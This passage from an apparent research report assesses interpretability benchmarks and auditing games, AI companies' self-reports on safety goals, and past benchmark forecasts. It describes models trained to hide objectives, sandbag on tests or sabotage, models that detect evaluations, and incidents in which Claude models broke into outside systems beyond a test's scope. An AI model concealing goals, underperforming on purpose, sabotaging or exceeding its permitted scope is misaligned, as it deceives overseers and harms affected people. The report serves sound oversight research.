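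Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training). For detection, simple methods such as subtracting average activations did best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task, which is consistent with the negative findings Google DeepMind published two months later.

The steering result depended partly on how researchers chose the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to help select and label autoencoder features, and came close to the score of a standard fine-tuning method on AxBench. They call this a partial rebuttal, which seems right. Autoencoders contain more useful features than the first test suggested, but finding them took the kind of labelled data that simpler methods also use. The fine-tuning method had also scored below prompting.

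SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, applies eight measures to more than 200 autoencoders, comparing them only with one another. Improvements on the usual measures, such as how well an autoencoder copies the model's activity, did not reliably improve results on practical tasks. One newer design was slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at separating concepts. So an announcement that an autoencoder is the most accurate yet is weak evidence that it is the most useful.

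### How "loss recovered" flatters

Many papers on autoencoders report the "loss recovered". A language model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so lower is better. Researchers replace the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's copy and measure the loss again. They then compare the damage with that of deleting the activity altogether:

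loss recovered = 1 − (loss with copy − original loss) / (loss with deletion − original loss)

In an example from the discussion of Bushnaq's post, the original loss is 2, the copy raises it to 3, and deletion raises it to 13. The loss recovered is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. But a loss of 13 is worse than the 10.8 a program would get by giving equal probability to each of 50,000 words. Because deletion damages the model this badly, almost any copy scores well by comparison.

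Bushnaq's estimates in the previous section instead used equivalent training compute, the amount needed to train a model that performs as badly as the damaged one. The "Chinchilla" study, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, provides a formula for the conversion. For models trained with the best balance of size and data, it implies that

loss = 1.69 + k / C^0.154,

where C is the training compute and k is a constant. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. If L is the original loss and L′ is the loss with the copy, k cancels out, and the equivalent share of the original compute is

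[(L − 1.69) / (L′ − 1.69)]^6.5

If the original loss is 2 and a copy raises it to 2.2, this is (0.31/0.51)^6.5, or 3.9%. Throughout the table, the original loss is 2 and the loss with deletion is 13.

| Loss with the copy | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 99.1% | 16% |
| 2.2 | 98.2% | 3.9% |
| 2.5 | 95.5% | 0.2% |
| 3.0 | 90.9% | 0.008% |

The exact shares depend on the formula, which researchers at Epoch AI re-estimated in 2024. Their version gives 1.6% instead of 3.9% in the second row. With either version, a copy can score 98% and still lose most of what the training achieved.

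Other researchers largely agreed with Bushnaq that loss recovered is misleading, but pointed out that it is hard to find the right formula for a particular model. One argued that an autoencoder can be useful despite a large loss of equivalent compute, and that practical tasks are a better test. Bushnaq added that a network's own neurons reproduce its activity perfectly without explaining anything.

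Researchers can also improve the score without improving the explanation. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) describes fine-tuning the language model to work better with the autoencoder's copy of its activations. This lowers the loss, but the autoencoder then describes a slightly different model from the original. A forecaster needs the raw losses because the percentage can't be converted without them.

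### The first auditing games

Auditing games test something closer to what safety teams need. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who knew nothing about the objective. The model had learned 52 false claims about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One claim, according to *Diff Mining* (2026), was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model tried to do what it believed reward models preferred, and its developers trained it to hide this.

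Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and ordinary conversation. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. The game therefore shows that an audit with full access can succeed, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also had the data. Even if all four teams had worked under the same conditions, three successes out of four would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 34% to 92%.

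Human teams can't play the same auditing game twice, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it repeatedly. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. But the developers had used the same game to improve the agent, so agents may win less often with a new model.

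*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, describes a later, harder game with ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. Talking to the models was not enough to identify the underperformers. Autoencoders and probes showed promise only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming. The researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that the tools would have worked during the game.

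Anthropic has also tested its own audit on models with planted flaws. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. Even an audit that catches such models only half the time would have a one in eight chance of catching all three.

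### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the single target with 56 models. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, in four versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The versions differed in whether they were trained on documents that describe the behaviour or conversations that show it, and in whether the later training against confessing was weaker or stronger. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

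With conversation alone, the agent won 35.5% of the time. The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. One of these, which has the target continue raw text outside the chat format, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or change the model's internal activity did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had made the target:

- On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
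- On models trained on conversations, with the same weaker training, they made a difference of less than one point.
- With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on the first kind of model and 3.8 on the second.

Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, but they clearly helped in some cases. On one model whose outputs were sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's wins from 1 to 8 out of 16, though other tools reached 14 or 15.

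Some agents also did worse with a tool because they investigated its false leads and missed behaviours they would otherwise have found. Others received relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, so Sheshadri and colleagues warn against judging a tool by its output alone. They used a fairly small AI model as the investigator, and a stronger one might make better use of the tools.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms. An auditor who gets ten guesses also has an easier job than a safety team that must decide whether to release a model.

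### Some planted flaws are too easy to find

An auditing method can score perfectly when the flaw it looks for is unusual enough. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports that the feature for a planted objective ranked first in all six runs. The objectives included promoting a fictional dessert and defending Ptolemy's astronomy. The researchers also ranked features by comparing texts that showed the objective with texts that didn't, which an auditor could do only after suspecting that objective.

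Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much a tool's score depends on the method used to plant a behaviour in a model. They trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They kept the quirk about equally strong within each group, so a tool's scores should have stayed the same if they depended only on the behaviour, but the scores varied greatly. Quirks were often harder to find when mixed into the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise, and generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model.

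A flaw can also be easy to find because the model will describe it. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the more readily a model described its planted bias, the more often an auditor found it through conversation, with a correlation of 0.79. An interpretability tool may then seem to help when a better question would also have found the flaw.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) removed this problem by controlling what the models said about themselves. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request if oversight is low and logging is off. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some falsely, and some not at all. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

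When the models' explanations were true, asking the models for them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When the explanations were false or missing, methods that measure how sensitive the decision is to each input raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that most tools mainly detected what the inputs were, not which ones drove the decision. The models had only 2 billion parameters and followed artificially neat rules, but that should have made them easier to interpret.

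### Behaviour that nobody planted

The most direct check on these games is to test whether the same tools help with behaviour that arose by itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from ordinary prompts. In one, a model misstated the range of a programming function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. The names of the function's inputs had misled the model, since the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers when the researchers renamed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

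Experiments like this provide a known answer without requiring a planted flaw. The team showed an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the change had moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if by at most 15.

Some agents could also use one of three tools that had succeeded in earlier auditing games: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences.

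None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two main target models, whichever of three leading AI models was the agent. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings did not help. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For changes that altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

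Karvonen and colleagues explain the difference convincingly. A planted secret often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, which an auditor can look for, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. Their test has limits too. The agents could read the target's activity but not change it, and some of the outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Anyone who can run the model could also test the change directly, but safety teams most need these tools for questions that no such experiment can settle.

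*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports changes that improve these autoencoders on several auditing tasks and reduce their false statements. Every score rose early in training, but some auditing scores fell with further training. A developer who reports only one score can therefore improve it while making the tool worse at something else.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

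In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's capability. They combined dozens of models' results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated closely with it, and also with training compute. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

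A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models give fewer false answers about medicine, users are safer, whatever the cause. But a high correlation undermines the inference that safety research caused the improvement, or that safety is catching up with capability. The correlation depends on which models are in the sample, and it could weaken if developers began to train specifically for the safety property.

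Auditing benchmarks have a related weakness, because the auditor is now usually an AI model. If next year's agent wins 60% of the games on AuditBench, the tools may have improved, or the agent may be better at asking questions. The useful figure is the difference between the same agent's results with and without the tools. Whether the total score reaches a given level depends mostly on general AI progress, so forecasters should assign it a correspondingly high probability.

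### From a benchmark to a frontier model

Benchmark gains best predict results on similar tests. If a circuit-finding method does best on several of MIB's models, it will probably do well on another open model of similar size. Repeated poor results are also informative. Sparse autoencoders brought little or no benefit on MIB, AuditBench, Pando and the test of natural behaviours, which used different models and tasks, so a single badly designed benchmark is unlikely to be the cause. Better ways of choosing features could still improve the results, as they did on AxBench.

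Success on planted flaws is much weaker evidence about the largest models. All three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had helped in earlier games, but none helped with natural behaviours. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to these results, as for the twelve claims in the previous section, gives the next such tool a 20% chance of helping. However, all three tools read the same kind of activity, so their results may count as only one failure, which would raise the chance to 33%. A starting estimate between 20% and 33% is reasonable for a new tool that has succeeded only on planted flaws. It should be higher if the developers kept the auditor the same, used several planting methods and included models with no flaw.

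These figures are for open models with 8 and 27 billion parameters. Companies use interpretability tools on their private models, for instance to judge whether a model recognised a test without saying so, and nobody knows the right answer in those cases. A forecaster can therefore think it very likely that a developer will use a tool with good benchmark scores, but much less likely that an outside test will show the tool's findings about that developer's model to be correct.

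## How reliable AI companies' reports on their own safety work have been

Outsiders seldom get to run tests inside AI companies, so most of what forecasters know about safety work on the largest models comes from the companies' own accounts of how well it worked. These accounts are hard to score because companies rarely name a result and a date in advance. Anthropic names both in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and then publicly grades itself.

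### Seven graded goals

The first goals date from 19 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) calls them a "forcing function" for getting departments to work together. It reserves the right to change them, but says it will try not to lower its ambitions simply because it can't deliver. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the earlier wording of each finished goal, so anyone can see what changed. The table counts two security projects separately, so it has seven graded goals.

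| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome | Judge, and what outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished 29 March | Anthropic; the report is internal |
| Choose and start "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Done by 2 April | Anthropic; names of two projects |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Done by 8 July | Anthropic; the proposals |
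| First phase of a highly secure research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | None | "Broadly achieved" | Anthropic; a short description |
| Prototype of "provable inference" | 30 September 2026 | None | Achieved, under a new name | Anthropic; a short description |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate or high, depending on the part | Retired 19 October | Anthropic; system cards and risk reports |
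| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed 6 October 2026 | Anthropic; summary figures |

By its own count, Anthropic completed six of the seven goals. If each goal had to be met in full by its original deadline, only three count: the data-retention report, the inference prototype and the red-teaming system. Anthropic logged two others one day and seven days late, though it may have finished the work on time. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, as for the interpretability claims earlier, gives a success rate of 78% by Anthropic's count, 44% by the strict count, and 67% if the two late entries are added to the strict count. All three rates partly reflect the choice of goals, since a company will meet most of its goals if it chooses ones it expects to meet.

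The red-teaming goal has the best evidence. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the targets here were the classifiers that stop Claude from helping people make weapons. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past them. It tested its automated attacker on eight of the questions it had set those outsiders, against three generations of classifier. The attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed one or two days, while the human contests ran for weeks or months.

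An outside judge would probably have counted this goal as met, but the test was narrower than the goal. Anthropic had promised a method for chemical and biological weapons but reported a comparison for biological weapons only. It had also promised to match the participants' collective abilities, but it made the comparison with the single best submission, which leaves out whatever the others found.

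Five more goals were open on 19 October.

| Open goal | Target date | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | A published proposal |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Effective investigations with little or no human involvement, at first for some cyberattacks |
| "Eyes on everything" inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Central records of critical AI development, which AI then searches for problems |
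| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | A published proposal, or an explanation of why there is none |
| Broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | A "strong majority" of a list of improvements |

Anthropic can hardly miss the January policy goal, because publishing an excuse would meet it. A forecaster should put the chance that the company will record it as met above 90%, and would learn almost nothing from a success. The security goal is harder, but Anthropic decides what counts as a strong majority and whether each item on the list is finished. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same complaint about the company's wider safety policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That policy requires a "strong argument" that risks are under control, and Anthropic judges whether the argument is strong enough. Mowshowitz concedes that the obvious alternative,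 a government with an arbitrary veto over new models, also has dangers.

### The interpretability goal

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public statement of how its models should think and behave. To uphold it, the company promised to keep the public version up to date and to check a sample of its training data against it. It also promised alignment assessments that used interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It said it would "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models were aligned, probably by testing its assessment on models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

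Anthropic was moderately confident that it would keep its promises about the published text and the training data. For the alignment assessments, it had high confidence in the parts that did not involve interpretability and moderate confidence in those that did. It worried that interpretability work on a new model might not be finished before release. It also said that its red-teaming had been limited so far and that it would need to do more.

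In July, Anthropic changed the deadline for updating the public text from 90 days after "relevant internal updates" to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new version. The company called this a clarification, but it also makes the 90 days start later.

The goal was due on 1 October. On 19 October Anthropic retired it and reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, with evidence in all recent system cards. This shows that interpretability was used, but not whether it revealed anything that behavioural tests would have missed, which was the question the goal had posed. The company had tested its arguments on misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had also stopped routine checks of the training data because they found nothing its existing reviews had missed. A later rerun flagged nothing, which could mean that the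 data were clean or that the check was poor at finding problems. Planting a few bad examples would distinguish between these explanations, but Anthropic mentions no such test.

The shortfall in red-teaming matters more than the half-sentence about it suggests. In March METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because models can often tell when someone is testing them. The direct way to measure that sensitivity is to try the assessment on models that hide their misalignment. The three saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues' audit caught had not been trained in concealment, so catching them does not answer METR's objection.

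Treated as a forecast, this goal splits into two questions. "Will Anthropic feature interpretability in its system cards?" resolves yes, and "Will it thoroughly red-team its alignment arguments by 1 October?" resolves no, on the company's own account. It is uncertain which confidence level applied to the second question, because red-teaming an assessment that includes interpretability falls under both headings. "Moderate" also has no number attached. If it means about 65%, one early success in red-teaming and one retired goal are roughly what a well-calibrated company would produce, though two cases can't show more than that.

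The alignment part of Anthropic's roadmap has no dated goal, only a plan to keep the published Constitution within the 90-day rule. Anthropic says it is reflecting on which alignment goals work best. The company still expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams. It thinks AI could plausibly do this as soon as early 2027.

### A moved date and a new name

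The secure research environment was meant to show what Anthropic's work would look like under extreme security, and how much slower it would be. The first phase, an inventory of components with a rough analysis of costs, was due on 15 May. On 5 May, the company moved the date to 30 September to free people for other security work, and said it doubted isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. For a while the roadmap also gave the new date as 15 September, a typo that Anthropic corrected on 29 July. Anyone who wrote a forecast question from the roadmap before the correction could have copied the wrong deadline.

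By October Anthropic had built prototype environments, which the first phase did not require, and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had done little work on the physical security that the wider project was supposed to simulate. Anthropic was late but had not simply scaled back the project, though a forecast that relied on the May date would still have been wrong.

Anthropic renamed the other project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", on the grounds that there are several ways to get high assurance and "provable" suggested too narrow an approach. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and the project was meant to sign each output so that it could be traced to a particular set of weights. Anthropic reports that a prototype runs on its production systems and that all internal traffic is signed. It says the signatures have already exposed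 one rare and harmless glitch.

Readers could easily confuse "inference verification", a new name, with neural network verification, but it checks only which weights produced an output. If an attacker replaced Claude with a copy that had a hidden backdoor, the check should expose the swap, because the outputs would no longer come from the approved weights. If the backdoor was already in the approved weights, every output would pass. The technique is useful against theft and tampering, but it proves nothing about a network's behaviour, so a forecast question about verified networks should exclude it by name.

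### What METR accepted and what it found inadequate

Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. The August edition covers February to July 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded commentary on that edition, the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with several claims. The company says its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they keep hidden. It also says that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, partly because its alignment assessment found none, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if something went wrong. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review provides little outside scrutiny.

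In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

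METR agreed that risk was low but found the safety report inadequate. Forecasters also need to know the reasons for the low rating, because limited capability stops being a reason as models improve. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The results looked roughly on trend, but the tasks were no longer hard enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do. If the low rating depends mostly on what models can't do, it is weak evidence about the risk from models in 2027.

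Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR's other reviews follow the same pattern, in which the conclusion is tolerable but the argument for it is weak. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted Anthropic's risk rating of "very low". In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk from models automating research, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this claim. By November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)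 that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough for its agreement to count. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and has no powers that Anthropic couldn't take away. These are good reasons to discount METR's agreement somewhat, but weaker reasons to discount its criticism, since friendship would tend to soften criticism. Gyges was also writing before the two critical reviews of October and November.

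### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The clearest known case of selective reporting concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. In August the company told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

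Nothing in the public sentence was false. But under the February version of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated research was a system that could compress two years of progress into one, so it mattered to readers whether the company was above or below 2. An estimate of 1.97 can't settle that, because METR's own main analysis, which compared the growth of benchmark scores before and after October 2025, gave 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The August report also lists a change to the threshold, so a forecast about crossing it has to specify which version applies.

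Employees' impressions of their own productivity were a poor guide for forecasting research progress. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while most of the METR team thought the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both estimates could be right, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still wait days for a training run.

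METR was free to publish its overall conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't redo the analysis. Anthropic said the details could help competitors go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check.

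### Mistakes the companies did not know about

A company can also mislead people by not looking hard enough. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a batch containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the missing batch in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious.

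The first disclosure was honest but incomplete, and the prospect of an outside reader helped to correct it. In another case, an outside body, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported the problem first. It said in August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In October, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that this had happened in nine of 43 runs.

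According to the August risk report, the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months that nobody at Anthropic noticed. The company later changed its rating for that period to a worse one. The earlier rating had been too favourable, although nobody had lied.

The closest thing to a false statement in this record is Anthropic's interpretation of the break-ins. It told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from this view. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included the letter in a list of its failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. He also listed decisions that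 had cost it money for the sake of safety, including its support for a California law on AI safety and its strict biological safeguards. Such decisions are evidence about the company's motives, but they don't make a particular number in a report more accurate.

### Dated goals at other companies

Other developers have occasionally set dated safety goals, without stating how confident they were. In May 2024 Google DeepMind said it aimed to fully implement its new Frontier Safety Framework by early 2025. In February 2025 it reported using the framework to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0, so by its own account it met the goal. A month later Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it didn't publish the model card with safety results until some weeks after that.

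xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but did not publish it until August. In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

These cases differ too much to average, but they suggest that companies keep promises to publish a document, if sometimes late, and are much less likely to keep promises about research results. Comparable outside assessments would be more useful than each company's own goals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a first one, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that companies use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

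### What happened to capability scores

Capability scores are easier to check than safety claims, because outsiders can often run the released model. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many private versions on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

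If each measurement had a typical error of 10 points, picking the best of 27 equally good versions would alone inflate the score by about 20 points on average. A simpler problem was that Meta's second-place version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, as Meta had said in its announcement. The version that people could download came 32nd when the site tested it.

A company can report a higher score than outside testers later measure without having invented it, as happened with OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that the model solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, measured about 10% for the released model in April 2025. OpenAI had probably used more computing power per problem, and the released model and the set of problems also differed slightly.

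In both cases the published number described something real that customers could not buy. Safety claims have the same weakness, which is harder to discover because outsiders cannot download a company's monitoring system and rerun it.

### How much weight to give a self-report

An AI company may round its benchmark scores up and its risk estimates down, because its incentives differ for each. In the debate over Claude Mythos Preview's abilities, Barnes, a co-author of METR's October review, pointed to the obvious commercial reason for playing up a model's capabilities and its lead over competitors. A company has more reason to play down risk and the speed of automated research, since crossing its own threshold brings extra duties and bad publicity. Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public, which makes good news more valuable and false statements legally dangerous. This favours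 careful wording and narrow tests over outright fabrication.

Yet companies regularly publish information that hurts them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with alarming disclosures it did not have to make, including that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. Google DeepMind also published negative results on sparse autoencoders. Companies also have evidence that no outsider could collect, such as those 481 million transcripts. A forecaster who ignored self-reports would miss most of what is known about the largest models.

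A company's admission that its safety work fell short deserves far more weight than its report of a success. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Anthropic would say its red-teaming fell short if it had, and a 2% chance if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then 25, so an admission would raise the probability of a shortfall from 40% to 94%.

The record in the first table gives a rough ratio for an announced success. Two goals clearly failed the strict reading. Anthropic described one as broadly achieved and retired the other, so the chance that it announces success when a strict judge would disagree may be around 50%. If it announces nearly every real success, say 95%, the ratio is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. This estimate rests on only two failures, so the true ratio could easily be 1.3 or 4.

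If a forecaster gives the system for investigating attacks, due on 1 January 2027, a 50% chance of meeting its goal as originally worded, an announcement of success should raise that to about 66%. The forecaster should probably be 95% confident in the announcement's specific figures, since invented numbers have been so rare. If METR or another outsider then confirms the result with full access and publishes its evidence, the forecast for meeting the goal can go above 90%.

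## How past forecasts of safety research turned out

Hardly anyone outside the AI companies has made a numerical forecast of progress in safety research for a specific date and then checked it against the result. The best-documented exception is a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, set up in 2021.

### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt's research group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best published score on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other three measured capability. MATH is a set of competition problems for school students, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects, and Something Something v2 tests how well a program recognises what happens in short videos. The forecasters gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could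 check their ranges as well as their central guesses.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

If the 90% ranges had been accurate and the four results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI progress, the forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely.

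The MATH forecast of 12.7% was too low, however, only because Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the forecast's target date. The day before, the record was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high.

Robust accuracy was the only score to fall short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. Steinhardt's reasoning for the following year's forecasts, published in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), points to a likely cause. Steinhardt expected most gains on MMLU to come from general improvements to language models, which companies were going to make anyway. No comparable commercial effort was raising robust accuracy on small photographs, so it improved only when researchers worked on it directly.

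The best score on RobustBench rose by less than a point between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022. No network reached the forecast 70.4% until 2023, at least six months late. This is still weak evidence that safety lags behind expectations, because the shortfall was 3.8 points on one benchmark and within the forecasters' range.

Lack of effort explains only part of the errors on capability. The average payout was about $20 per question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. By June 2022, the actual score had already reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

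In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland (2022) reports coming 70th out of 146 in the Hypermind contest despite badly underestimating scores on both MATH and MMLU. Lifland attributes the errors to overlooking how quickly scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise and how many easy improvements remained after GPT-3. On another benchmark, SuperGLUE, programs had overtaken people within about a year and a half.

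### Extending the trend or asking experts

Steinhardt published the reasoning behind the forecasts for June 2023, so we can compare methods on the same questions. The MATH record had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, or about 2.9 points a month. Twelve more months at that pace would add 34.8 points, bringing the record to 85.1%. Progress on a benchmark usually slows after the first jump, so Steinhardt guessed that it would continue at 60% of the earlier pace, which gives 71%.

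MMLU scores had been rising by 1.2 points a month, and Steinhardt guessed that they would keep rising at 75% of that pace. The forecast started from 74.2%, an estimate of what a model would score if it combined the strengths of the two best existing models.

| Method | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Trend at full pace | 85.1% | 89% |
| Trend at a reduced pace | 71% | 85% |
| Steinhardt's final median | 73% | 82% |
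| Hypermind's median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

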